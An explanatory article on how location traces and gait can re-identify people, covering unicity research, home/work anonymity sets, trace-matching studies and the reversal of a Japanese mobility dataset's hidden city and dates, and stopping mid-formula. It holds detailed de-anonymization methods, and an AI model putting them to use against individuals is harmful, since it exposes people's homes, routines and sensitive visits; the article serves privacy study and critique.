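# Re-identifying people from location traces and gait as AI improves

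## What it takes to identify someone from their movements

Re-identification means linking a record to a real person after someone has removed the name and other direct identifiers from it. Movement records are unusually vulnerable to this because people return to the same home and workplace and walk in much the same way wherever they go. A location trace is a time-ordered list of the places where one device or person was recorded. Gait is the way a person walks, including posture, limb movement and rhythm, and a video camera or a phone's motion sensor can capture it. Skilled analysts have long been able to identify people from both, though slowly, and AI models now do a growing part of that work.

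Suppose a company sells a file of phone locations with a code in place of each owner's name. Phone 4471 is at the same house nearly every night and at the same secondary school from Monday to Friday. Calling its owner "identifiable" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of three things a buyer might do: single out the record, link it to another record, or name the person.

### Singling out, linking and naming

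Singling out means finding that only one record in a dataset fits what is known. If no other phone in the file combines that house with that school, anyone who knows those two facts can pick out phone 4471, possibly without knowing whose it is. Each fact can be common on its own, as long as the combination is unique. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a suit has a dog.

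Linking means establishing that two records concern the same person. Suppose code 4471 disappears from the file in March, and on the same day a new code, 9082, starts to appear at the same house and the same school. A buyer can join the two records without learning the person's name. The records may also be in different files, such as one from a weather app and one from a running app. *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, counts both situations as linkage. A link need not be certain. The law firm William Fry summarizes the 2026 draft's test as whether a record matches one in another dataset "with certainty or high likelihood".

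Identifying the person behind a trace by name requires outside information that links a place or habit to a name. An address register might list four residents at the house, and the school's website might list its staff. If one name is on both lists, that person is very probably 4471. Everything else in the trace can then be linked to them, including the clinic visit in February, which wasn't used to identify them.

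A phone in a block of sixty flats can be unique in the file while its owner stays unnamed, because no public list shows which residents live in which flat. Sometimes, though, the company that holds the location data already has the name. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how police investigated a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia with location data from Google. Google first gave them nameless records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the bank during a one-hour window. Officers cut the list to nine and received two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside that circle. They then cut it to three, and Google supplied the names and phone numbers it had on file, so the police never had to search for a name.

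European regulators use some of these words more broadly. For the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently, even without knowing their names. In this sense, an advertising firm identifies a visitor when it recognizes their browser from its technical settings and picks adverts accordingly. Under the draft, an isolated record is therefore a warning sign, and the next step is to check whether anyone could use it to single out the person behind it. Computer scientists usually use "singling out" more narrowly, to mean that exactly one record fits.

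### Anchors, codes and the word "anonymized"

Phone 4471 is easy to work with because of its anchors, the places a person returns to regularly, especially home and work. Simple clustering algorithms are enough to find these places in a trace (Primault, Boutet and colleagues, 2018, *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy*). The software groups nearby points, keeps the groups where the phone stayed for some time, and compares the times of day and days of the week. A cluster recorded mostly at night and at weekends is probably home, and one recorded mostly between nine and five on weekdays is probably work. The EDPB uses almost the same case as an example of data that fail its test for anonymity. Its example is a set of 24-hour tracks from a mobile app, without names, in which one user spends every weekday night in a particular residential building and office hours in a particular commercial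 building. Anyone can infer that user's home and work addresses and add them to the record.

The file containing 4471 is pseudonymized, meaning that a code replaces each name but still links all of one person's records. *Pseudonymisation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), repeats the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under that definition, nobody can attribute the data to a specific person without additional information, which its holder must keep separately and under safeguards. In the simplest case, this information is the table that matches codes to names. Securing the table does not stop a buyer from trying to identify people from the places in their records.

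The best-known example involves search queries rather than locations. In 2006 the internet company AOL released three months of search queries from more than 650,000 users, with each user's ID replaced by a number. Outsiders identified some of the users by reading together all the queries under one number. The Article 29 Working Party cited the episode as a typical misunderstanding of what a pseudonym does.

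Data are anonymized once nobody can identify people from them by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. In the Working Party's example, records of individual journeys remain personal data after a transport operator removes the names, at least while anyone still has the raw records. If the operator deletes the raw records and publishes only that a route has 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays, that figure is anonymous. The EDPB adds that the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality but need not be zero, and that it can differ from one holder of the data to another.

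Sellers use "anonymized" more loosely than the GDPR does. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports that data brokers routinely sell location data as anonymized after removing only the direct identifiers, leaving the traces at full resolution and often including device details. Under the GDPR, most of this data is pseudonymized at best. It is safest to read "anonymized" on a location dataset as a description of what the seller removed, and to assess separately whether a buyer could re-identify the people in it.

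### Where traces come from, and how precise they are

Phone networks produce the oldest kind of mass location record. Whenever a phone connects, the carrier logs the time and the cell site, and it keeps the logs for its own purposes, such as finding weak spots in coverage. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court described the records from an earlier robbery case. They located the suspect, Timothy Carpenter, about 101 times a day, each time to a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Those records date from around 2011, and networks with more and smaller cells can locate a phone more precisely.

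Apps can locate a phone far more precisely than cell-site records can, because a phone can combine several signals. In 2019, Google's Location History used GPS, nearby WiFi networks, Bluetooth beacons, cell sites and internet addresses. It logged a position about every two minutes, and could place a phone within about 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. A circle with a 20-metre radius covers roughly 1,260 square metres, which in a suburb is a handful of houses. The cell sectors in Carpenter's records were about 260 to 8,000 times that size.

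Advertising auctions spread app data more widely. When an app has an advertising slot to fill, it can send a request to an exchange, which offers the slot to many bidders. The request may contain the phone's advertising identifier and location, which the losing bidders see as well as the winner. Depending on what the app passes on, the location may be a GPS position accurate to several metres under open sky, or only a rough area guessed from the internet address. The broker datasets that Thees and colleagues describe contain GPS coordinates at intervals of less than a minute.

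Vehicles leave traces through built-in navigation, insurance trackers and toll tags. A satellite tracker follows a car closely along the road, while a toll tag records it only at toll gantries. Neither shows where the driver goes after leaving the car. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same point when it compared cars with phones, which people carry into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. A vehicle's trace can still reveal what a person does. The EDPB gives the example of a firm that collects taxi locations to plan routes, which also reveals when each driver takes a break.

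A fixed camera's position is known exactly, so each sighting is accurate to within a few metres and about a second, but movements between cameras go unrecorded. A number-plate reader records a plate, which whoever runs the vehicle register can match to a keeper's name. An ordinary camera records a person's body, clothes and gait, and perhaps their face.

A WiFi access point or Bluetooth beacon can register nearby devices, which locates them to within some tens of metres. If a device's hardware address stays the same, the operator of several access points can join the sightings into a trace. Researchers have also used radio waves to sense people's bodies, because a person walking through the signal disturbs it whether or not they carry a phone.

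Precision matters more for naming a person than for singling them out. A combination of several rough places and times can still be rare, so visits to a four-square-mile sector at particular hours on particular days may be enough to tell one phone from all the others in the file. Researchers measure this as unicity, the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of random points from their trace. But getting from a trace to a name through an address requires knowing the building, and a sector that size may contain thousands of homes.

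### Matching a walk to a person

To identify someone from gait alone, you need to already have a recording of the same person labeled with their name, because a gait recording contains no address and no public directory lists people by their walk. In gait recognition, the probe is the recording to identify, such as ten seconds of an unknown person crossing a station concourse. The gallery is the set of known people with whom the software compares the probe. The software scores how similar the probe is to each person in the gallery and ranks them.

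Linking is easier because it doesn't require names. If software matches the same gait on a dozen cameras, the camera locations and the times of the sightings form a location trace, even if the person wasn't carrying a phone. That trace can have anchors like any other.

The difficulty of identifying someone depends heavily on whether they are certain to be in the gallery. In a closed-set search they are, so the software only has to rank them first, and accuracy for gait is usually measured by how often it does. In an open-set search the person may be missing, so the software must also be able to return no match. The operator therefore sets a threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match. A high threshold makes the system miss people who are in the gallery, while a low one makes it mistake strangers for people they resemble.

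The second error becomes more likely as the gallery grows. Suppose that a stranger's walk wrongly passes the threshold against any one gallery member with probability *f*, and that the comparisons are independent. With *N* people in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* were 0.1%, a made-up figure, the chance would be about 10% for a gallery of 100 people and about 63% for a gallery of 1,000. Real comparisons are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but it explains why a good closed-set result is weak evidence of how well a system would work with a camera in a railway station.

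Location traces raise the same problem. The trace of 4471 is the probe, and the address register and the school's staff page together form the gallery. If the trace belongs to a cleaner who is not on the staff page but lives with a teacher who is, a method that always returns its best candidate will wrongly return the teacher.

### Practical obscurity

For most of history, identifying someone from their movements took so much work that ordinary people had little reason to worry about it. American lawyers call this kind of protection "practical obscurity", a term from a 1989 Supreme Court decision on criminal records. Journalists had asked the FBI for its file of arrests, charges and convictions on a person allegedly involved in organized crime. The items in such files had been public at some point, somewhere in local justice systems. The Court still let the FBI refuse because, as the U.S.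 Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) explains, a computerized compilation of scattered, hard-to-find facts affects privacy in a way the scattered facts do not. The Court also observed that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the items if they had been freely available.

People's movements used to be protected partly by the effort it took to watch them. Tailing a suspect for any length of time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", in a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court has quoted repeatedly. Phones removed the need for that work because they produce location traces for everyone, including people whom nobody suspected at the time.

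An analyst still had to work out whose phone it was by deciding which cluster was home, checking what kind of building stood there, looking for its residents, comparing them with whatever was at the other anchor, and ruling out the wrong candidates. Thees and colleagues argue that the bottleneck was this work, not any lack of uniqueness in the traces. A rough calculation supports their argument, since at an assumed three hours per phone, identifying the owners of a million phones would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. A journalist or a jealous ex-partner could justify the hours for one target. Almost everyone else in the file was safe because nobody had the time to identify them, which Thees and colleagues call "de facto anonymity".

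An LLM agent, meaning a large language model that plans steps, searches the web and uses tools without a person directing each step, is well suited to this kind of work. The EDPB expects agents to further cut the time and cost of re-identification and to speed up the gathering of scattered information, at least where the sources are public. Time, cost and available technology are part of the legal test for whether data are anonymous, so a dataset can stop being anonymous even if its contents don't change. The EDPB accepts this and says that such data become personal data again. It also warns against assuming that nobody would want to re-identify the data, since motives are hard to demonstrate and can change.

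Even when software does the labour, other obstacles to identification remain. Searching cannot find a staff list that nobody has published, or tell apart two housemates who work in the same building. Software can also quickly attach the wrong name to a trace, which harms someone who was never in the data. Automation therefore does not by itself determine how many people in a file like the one with 4471 are exposed.

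## Why a few location points single out one person

Someone who knows where a person was at a few moments can often pick out that person's trace from a file of millions. Unicity measures how often this works. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues made the measure widely known with *Unique in the crowd* (2013), a study of mobile phone records, and researchers have argued ever since about how well it predicts real attacks.

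### How researchers measure unicity

In this research a point is a place and a time together, such as the area around one phone mast between 8 and 9 a.m. on 3 March. To test one user, researchers draw *m* points at random from that user's trace and call the set *P*. They then count the traces in the file that contain every point in *P*, a number that *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) writes as *M*(*P*). It is always at least one, because the user's own trace contains the points. If it is exactly one, the points single out the user. Unicity is the share of users for whom that happens:

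*U*(*m*) = (users with *M*(*P*) = 1) ÷ (all users tested)

For phone 4471, two randomly drawn points might be the house at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday and the school at 10 a.m. on a Thursday. Perhaps 40 phones in the file have the first point and 300 have the second, but only 4471 has both, so *M*(*P*) = 1. If both points were lessons at the school in the same week, they would match most of the staff. Researchers run the test on many users so that lucky and unlucky draws average out.

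De Montjoye and colleagues used 15 months of call records from 1.5 million customers of one phone operator. Two random points singled out about 50% of them, and four points singled out 95%, according to the survey by Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019), *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*. In a Japanese dataset of 100,000 people, one point singled out about 13% and two points singled out 97%. An attacker might get such points from geotagged posts or check-ins, or by seeing someone make a call.

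In one set of tests that Fiore and colleagues describe, two GPS positions were enough to single out every person. But those datasets covered between 20 and 536 people, so the tests are poor evidence about populations of millions. *There goes Wally* (2018) found that three or four locations revealed within a single day were enough to pick out one trace among tens of millions.

### How much information a point supplies

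Four location points can single out one person among 1.5 million because each point can supply many bits of information. One bit halves a group of candidates, so picking one person from 1.5 million takes log₂(1,500,000), or about 20.5 bits. Learning a point that appears in a share *p* of users' traces supplies −log₂(*p*) bits, so a point that one user in 1,000 has supplies about 10 bits. Two such points leave one or two other candidates on average, and a third almost always rules them out.

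Popular places help less to identify someone because more people have them in their traces. The table shows this for a file of 1.5 million users, using made-up shares of users with each point in their traces and assuming that the points are independent.

| Where the phone was | Users with that point | Bits per point | Other users expected to fit two such points | Other users expected to fit four |
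|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main railway station at rush hour | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 3,750 | 9 |
| Suburban shopping centre on a Saturday | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 150 | 0.015 |
| Residential area at night | 1 in 2,000 | 11.0 | 0.4 | practically 0 |

The points in a real location trace are not independent, as the 2013 figures show. When an average of *λ* other people fit a set of points, the chance that nobody else does is roughly *e*^(−*λ*). If two points single out 50% of people, *λ* is about 0.7. If the points were independent, each would then have to fit about one user in 1,500, and three would single out more than 99.9% of people. The measured figure was only 95% even with four points.

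Much of the difference probably comes from repetition. A point drawn at random from a trace tends to fall where the person spends the most time, and a second night at home adds little to the first because the neighbours were home on both nights. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that the ten most visited places accounted for more than 85% of the activity in an average trace in its phone data.

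They also tested which features of a trace make it stand out. When they shuffled which times went with which places in each person's trace, unicity hardly changed. This suggests that unicity depends more on which places someone visits, and how often, than on the exact timetable. Artificial traces built from antennas chosen at random across the whole network had higher unicity than real ones, presumably because a real person's places are close together and their neighbours use many of the same ones.

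*There goes Wally* also found that matching became easier when the revealed locations were less popular. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) found that people's daily traces were more distinctive than those of taxis, and suggested that homes and workplaces might be the reason.

Because points differ so much in value, an average number of bits can be misleading. The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth (2³³ is about 8.6 billion) is right only if the information is spread evenly across people, as Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) point out in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. In their model, data with an average of 40 bits could correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how unevenly common and rare combinations are distributed. In the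 uneven case, many of the bits belong to people who were already unique, while other people remain hidden in large groups.

### Home and work as two points

Random points are convenient for testing, but an attacker who could choose would prefer a person's home and work locations. *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (Golle and Partridge, 2009) examines how many American workers share the same pair of home and work areas. It uses synthetic data on 103 million workers in 42 states, which the U.S. Census Bureau designed to preserve the number of people commuting between each pair of areas. Three separately generated versions of the data gave nearly identical results.

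They calculated each worker's anonymity set, the group of people with the same home and work areas, including the worker. For census blocks, which in a city are usually single blocks of buildings, the median size was 1. For census tracts, which are roughly as large as ZIP codes, it was 21, and for counties it was 34,980.

A typical tract is home to about 1,500 workers. Knowing the work tract as well narrows the group to 21 for the median worker, and about 5% of workers share their pair of tracts with no one else. Narrowing 103 million people to 21 takes about 22 bits of information, which would be enough to pick one person out of the 1.5 million in the 2013 study. People who live and work in the same tract are harder to single out, but only about 6% of workers do.

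Zang and Bolot (2011) studied more than 30 billion call records from 25 million phone users across the United States. They worked out each user's most visited places and tested areas ranging from a cell sector to a state. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, someone with people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of users from their two most visited towers. A tower usually covers more ground than a city block, which may explain why the figure is lower than Golle and Partridge's block-level result would suggest.

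Golle and Partridge acknowledge that there may be no directory linking a unique pair of areas to a name, but they still count the worker as exposed because nobody can know in advance which directories an attacker will have.

### What coarser data achieve

*Unique in the crowd* found that publishing larger areas and longer time intervals, an obvious defence, lowers unicity only slowly. *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) gives figures from a week of records on 2,161,500 phone users in Shanghai. With one-hour intervals and squares one kilometre wide, five points singled out more than 75% of users. Lengthening the interval from 30 minutes to four hours reduced unicity by 20%, and widening the squares from 250 metres to one kilometre reduced it by 26%.

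The first change made the intervals eight times longer, and the second made the squares sixteen times larger in area. If the percentages are proportional drops, both fit nearly the same rule of thumb, in which unicity falls with about the one-tenth power of the coarsening:

new unicity ≈ old unicity × *r*^(−0.1)

where *r* is how many times larger the areas or intervals become. The rule predicts drops of 19% and 24%, close to the measured ones. A tenfold coarsening multiplies unicity by 0.79, so 95% would become about 75%. Halving unicity would take a coarsening of 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousandfold, which would leave the data useless for most purposes.

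Counting bits of information helps explain why making location data coarser has so little effect. Making areas ten times larger removes at most about 3.3 bits from each point, or 13 bits from four points. If the four points originally supplied 10 bits each, about 27 of the 40 bits would remain, which is more than the 20.5 needed to single out one person in a crowd of 1.5 million. Coarsening starts to protect people properly only once it has removed this surplus.

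Two measurements from one city are weak evidence for a general rule, and the result also depends on how much the attacker knows. When *There goes Wally* compared entire daily traces instead of a few points, more than 90% stayed unique at a resolution of 5 km, whatever the time interval. An attacker who knows most of a person's day can lose much more detail and still identify them than one who knows five moments of it.

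### Unique in the file, unique in the population

Much of the criticism of unicity followed a second study from de Montjoye's group. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) applied the measure to three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people. Four purchases, each known only by place and time, singled out 90% of them, and knowing the price as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average. The abstract called these people "reidentified", but critics objected that the study had not re-identified anyone.

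Part of the objection is statistical. *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* distinguishes people who are unique in a sample from people who are unique in the population it came from. Anyone in the sample who is unique in the population is also unique in the sample, but someone who is unique in the sample may not be unique in the population. Suppose 4471's housemate teaches at the same school and uses an app that sells no data. The file then contains only one of the two phones with that home and workplace. An attacker looking for the housemate would find 4471 and take it for the right person.

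Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, made this argument against the credit card study, whose 1.1 million customers were probably only part of a country's population. They added that even a record unique in the whole population does not come with a name, and they doubted that many attackers could learn the shops, dates and approximate prices of a person's small purchases. Barth-Jones made a similar complaint about the whole field in slides for a Future of Privacy Forum (2016) event. The slides listed the confusion of sample uniqueness, population uniqueness and re-identifiability among six ways this research had failed policymakers.

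Sánchez and colleagues also wanted to show that anonymization works when done properly. They used nearly four million Californian hospital records and assumed that an attacker might know up to nine facts about a patient, such as age, sex, ZIP code and hospital. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in their *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that this dataset was nothing like modern data with many dimensions, on which such methods fail. The reply is convincing for location data. A publisher can decide how coarse to make nine fields, but a trace may contain hundreds of points, and the attacker might know any of them. The reply doesn't address the objection about names, though.

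El Emam, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP in 2015, treated the card users as a sample of a much larger population and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of around 20 million. If that were right, the size of a large dataset would be enough to keep most people in it from being singled out this way.

Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this on three months of phone records from one million people, with each record giving an antenna and an hour. They found that El Emam's method assumes everyone in the full dataset is either unique or has exactly one double. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%. Because the sample is a fifth of the full million, a person's double is missing from it 80% of the time, and the person then looks unique. If *a* is the share who are truly unique, then under the method's assumption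 *a* + 0.8(1 − *a*) = 0.86, so *a* = 0.3. The researchers measured unicity of about 0.7 in the full million. They also proved that the method always gives the lowest estimate consistent with the sample.

With four points, the measured unicity was 98% for one million people. For 60 million, about the population of a large European country, a statistical model gave an estimate of 93%. The model used the daily rhythm of phone use, how people divide their time among places, how many records each person has and where the antennas are.

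They also calculated a lower bound without the model. They proved that unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, provided the traces are independent draws from one underlying pattern of movement. If it kept falling at the rate measured just below one million people, four points would still single out 22% of 60 million people, and five points 87%. The true figures should be higher because the decline slows.

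The 93% is much less certain than the 98%. The paper's model estimates about 99% for 20 million people, which is higher than the figure measured for one million, even though unicity can only fall as a dataset grows. Across 63 versions of the model with different assumptions about people's activity and habits, the average estimate for 20 million people and four points was 88%, and the lowest was 43%. Even 43% is far above 1%, so the study refutes the claim that a large crowd is enough protection. But Farzanehfar and colleagues measured only uniqueness, and did not test whether an attacker could obtain four correct points or a name.

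An attacker can estimate how likely a match is to be correct even when the dataset is incomplete. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* revisits the case of William Weld, the Massachusetts governor whose medical records Latanya Sweeney re-identified in 1997 from a ZIP code, sex and date of birth. It estimates a 58% chance that Weld was unique on those facts and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second figure is higher because a guess between a few candidates can also be right. If the records had also included Weld's number of children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

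### Why unique traces are often hard to match

A unicity test makes the attacker's job unusually easy because the known points come from the trace itself and match it exactly, down to the antenna and the hour. Fiore and colleagues call this the best case for an attacker and unlikely in practice, where an attacker usually has to match data from two sources. As Kondor and colleagues explain in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017), a unicity test always has a correct match to find, and widening the search can only add false ones. With two sources, the search may have to be wider to find the correct match.

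In the Shanghai study, Wang and colleagues measured the difference using the phone operator's traces and the GPS positions that 56,683 of the same people had sent to the social network Weibo through its app. An algorithm took one person's Weibo positions and ranked the operator's 2.16 million traces by how similar they were. A correct match would link an anonymous phone trace to a Weibo account, and Weibo knows who its account holders are. The researchers could check every answer because they had a key showing which records belonged together, with the real account IDs removed.

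The best of seven published algorithms scored about 20% and the worst about 8%, even though five exact points singled out more than 75% of the operator's users. The score gives partial credit when the right trace ranks near the top but not first, so the share of people matched correctly on the first guess can be no higher than the score. The search was also closed-set, meaning that everyone being sought was in the data, so a real attack would probably be harder.

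The two sources often disagreed about where people were. For 37% of the Weibo records, the operator's data placed the phone more than two kilometres away in the same hour. Only 30% of the Weibo records fell in the same time slot as the operator's corresponding record. GPS often fails indoors and underground, apps reuse old positions to save battery, and the mast a phone connects to may be some distance away. The data were also sparse, averaging just over four Weibo records per person for the week. An algorithm that requires exact agreement will reject the right person in many of these cases.

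Wang and colleagues then wrote algorithms that allow for such errors. Allowing for errors in time helped more than allowing for errors in distance, since people tend to stay in one area while an app can report a position hours late. Their best version scored 41% for people with more than ten Weibo records, and 77% for those with about ten distinct places. The older algorithms scored low partly because of their design and partly because Weibo had so little data on most people. People who use the app all over the city are easier to identify than those who rarely open it.

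### How accuracy changes with the size of the crowd

Wang and colleagues could test their methods on two million traces, but researchers often have only a few thousand. Rocher and colleagues developed a formula for estimating how a method that works in a small group will perform in a larger one. It predicts correctness, *κ*, the share of people a method identifies correctly in a gallery of *n* people. In the simplest case, someone who shares the known facts with three others has a one-in-four chance of being picked correctly, and *κ* is the average of these chances. The expected value is

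*κ*(*n*) = (1/(*nd*)) × [Γ(1 + *α*) Γ(*n* + *d* + *α*) / (Γ(*d* + *α*) Γ(*n* + *α*)) − *α*]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The parameters *d* and *α* describe how people are spread across common and rare combinations of facts, and the researchers fit them to results from small galleries. In large galleries with a positive *d*, correctness falls roughly as *n*^(*d* − 1). If *d* is 0.9, a tenfold larger crowd lowers it by about a fifth, while at 0.5 the drop is about two-thirds.

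In the paper's example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Methods that recognize authors by their writing style lose accuracy quickly as the group grows, while the study's face recognition system loses it slowly. Location data seem closer to faces in this respect. *Expanding the attack surface*, which tests an attack that profiles people's behaviour, also found that accuracy on location data falls only slowly as more people are included.

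Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 accuracy curves. When they predicted results for galleries ten times larger than those measured, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching and 3.6 for matching on a few points, as in unicity tests. For machine-learning methods, including one that matches GPS traces, it was 10.2 points. The mathematical proof covers only exact matching, so support for the other two kinds comes from how well the curves fit. The formula also predicts only an average. If a method correctly identifies 5% of people, they may be the same people every time, because their homes, jobs or habits are unusual.

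## How anonymized location releases are reversed

Organizations that share location data often do more than replace names with codes. Some also hide the city and time of recording. Others publish only hourly counts of people in each place. Researchers have reversed both kinds of protection, though the evidence is much stronger for the first.

### Finding the city

YJMob100K is a public file of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days, based on data from Yahoo Japan. Its publishers divided an unnamed area into a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about 500 metres wide, and recorded every position as a cell, a half-hour slot and a day numbered from 0 to 74. Someone who knows that a colleague was at a certain station on the morning of 3 October can't look up matching records, because the file doesn't show which cell contains the station or which day is 3 October.

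*Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (Pintér, 2024) identified the city largely by eye. Japan's biggest cities are on the coast, so the emptiest parts of the grid were probably water. When Pintér flipped the grid, these areas matched the outlines of Ise Bay and Mikawa Bay, near Nagoya. Pintér then estimated each user's home cell from night-time activity. The number of homes per municipality correlated at 0.89 with the 2020 census.

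To identify the city in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi compared the square grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They tried all eight ways the grid could lie on a map, which are four rotations and their mirror images. They scored each comparison with a correlation that measures how well two maps agree on which places are busiest and emptiest. Nagoya matched best, and its correlation came close to the maximum of 1 when they grouped the cells into 25 large blocks to smooth out local noise.

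Larger cells would not have hidden the city, because Pintér could still locate Nagoya after merging the original cells into squares 4 km wide and adjusting one setting. The method also worked on data from Toronto, London, Helsinki and the Dallas–Fort Worth area.

### How precise the match is

To read a trace, an attacker also needs to know exactly where the grid lies on the map. Mishra and the other researchers moved the grid's centre in steps of 0.01 degrees, keeping each move that raised the correlation, until no move raised it further. They describe the result as "meter-level" and give the centre to six decimal places.

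The evidence doesn't support that description. Near Nagoya, 0.01 degrees is about 1.1 km from north to south and 0.9 km from east to west, or roughly two cells. A grid can in principle be placed more precisely than the width of its cells, because thousands of cells along coasts and roads help to fix its position. But a metre is one five-hundredth of a cell's width, and the researchers had no true position to check against. Pintér claimed an accuracy of 500 metres at best.

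One of the paper's coordinates is clearly wrong, possibly because of a misprint. The paper places cell (69, 110), which contains an exhibition centre, about 39 km east of the grid's centre. In a 200 by 200 grid, that cell can be at most about 15 km north, south, east or west of the centre.

The shape of the cells also matters. Pintér had to stretch the map by 10% horizontally and shrink it by 10% vertically to make it fit. This would be expected if each cell were 0.005 degrees on each side, which near Nagoya is about 456 metres wide and 556 metres tall. If so, treating the cells as 500-metre squares would misplace those at the edges by about 5 km.

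Even a perfect alignment would place a phone only within an area of about 25 hectares. That is enough to identify a neighbourhood, but in a city, an area that size can contain thousands of homes.

An attacker can sometimes recover locations to within about a metre if the published file still contains the precise positions in some form. Du, Pauskar and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Privacy Leakage from a Thousand Words* with dot maps, on which each dot might mark a patient's home. On their maps of the whole United States, one pixel covers about 5 km. But drawing software smooths a dot's edge by shading each pixel there according to how much of it the dot covers, so the shades change when the dot moves by a tiny fraction of a pixel. Their program redraws the map with slightly different positions until the shades match, and its average error was as low as about 1 metre. The U.S. Centers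 for Disease Control and Prevention had assumed in its guidance that maps of large areas would not identify anyone. Du and colleagues recommend rounding the coordinates before drawing the map, much as the publishers of YJMob100K rounded theirs to cells.

### Finding the dates

Mishra and the other researchers worked out the dates in YJMob100K from people's routines. They counted the users in the ten busiest residential cells during each half-hour, which gave every day a profile of 48 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the days into two groups. One had sharp morning and evening peaks, as commuting would produce, while the other had slower mornings and a gradual decline in the evening. Five days of the first kind usually preceded two of the second, so the researchers could tell weekdays from weekends and conclude that Day 0 was a Sunday.

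Five weekdays in the data looked like days off. The researchers searched Japan's holiday calendar from 2015 to April 2024 for a period with public holidays on exactly those days, and found only one, beginning on 15 September 2019.

| Day in the file | Date in 2019 | Public holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 16 September | Respect for the Aged Day |
| 8 | Monday 23 September | Autumn Equinox |
| 29 | Monday 14 October | Health and Sports Day |
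| 37 | Tuesday 22 October | Enthronement Ceremony Day |
| 50 | Monday 4 November | Culture Day (observed) |

Day 37 is the most useful of these because it matches the enthronement of Emperor Naruhito, a one-off holiday. The algorithm also classed day 59 as a day off, although it would be Wednesday 13 November, an ordinary working day. Other evidence still makes the dating convincing. Day 27, the quietest day in the residential cells, would be 12 October, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. Activity at the exhibition centre also rose during six events held there that autumn, and was highest during a motor show that drew about 205,900 visitors.

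### What the restored file exposes

The file's unicity was very high even before the researchers restored the places and dates. Two random points single out 97% of users, and three single out nearly everyone. Restoring the places and dates lets an outsider search the file using what they know about a person. The outsider may not know the time of a sighting to the half-hour, so the researchers also tried looser time windows. Two sightings then singled out one user in roughly 75% to 90% of searches, depending on the window, and three did so in more than 94%.

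The researchers also tested home and work locations, taking each user's main night-time cell as home and main office-hours cell as work. About 68% of users had a pair of cells that nobody else in the file shared. Adding the user's next most visited cell raised the figure to 91%, and adding one more raised it to 98%.

These percentages describe the file, not the city. Pintér estimates that the file covers about 1% of the area's population. If 38 other residents shared someone's home and work cells, the chance that none of them was in a random 1% sample would be 0.99³⁸, or about 68%. The typical user could therefore share their pair of cells with dozens of people outside the file. An attacker who already knows that their target is in the file can ignore those people.

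The researchers flagged every cell that contained a sensitive place, such as a hospital, a temple, a nightclub or a political party's office. Among users who had been in flagged cells, the flagged cell they visited most singled out well under 1%. The top two singled out about 9%, and the top three more than half. Flagged cells therefore help to single people out, but they reveal much less about anyone's health or beliefs. The sensitive places included pharmacies and shrines, and a person recorded in the same 25 hectares as a shrine may just live there.

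About 2,000 users had at least one record in a remote cell that nobody else in the file visited, so a single sighting of one of them there would be enough to find that person's whole trace.

The researchers restored place and time and measured how exposed the users were, but for ethical reasons they did not try to link traces to identities. They reported their findings to the dataset's publishers and Japan's privacy regulator. Other researchers still use the data, for example in *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of how much mobility prediction models memorize.

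### Rebuilding traces from counts

*Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that software can sometimes work out whether the same phones stayed in a place, even when only counts are published. Counts seem safer because they leave no individual records to search. For example, a phone company might report that 212 phones were using a mast between 9:00 and 9:30, without showing whether the same phones were there half an hour later.

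If a mast has three phones at 2 a.m. and three at 2:30, they are probably the same three. The software generalizes this guess. For each half-hour, it scores every possible link between a partly rebuilt trace and a next position, giving lower scores to more plausible links. It then looks for the set of links that uses each position once and has the lowest total score.

At night, the cost is the distance from the last position, since most people are asleep. During the day, the software assumes that people keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. If *q*(*t*) is someone's position in slot *t*, it predicts

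*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + [*q*(*t*) − *q*(*t* − 1)]
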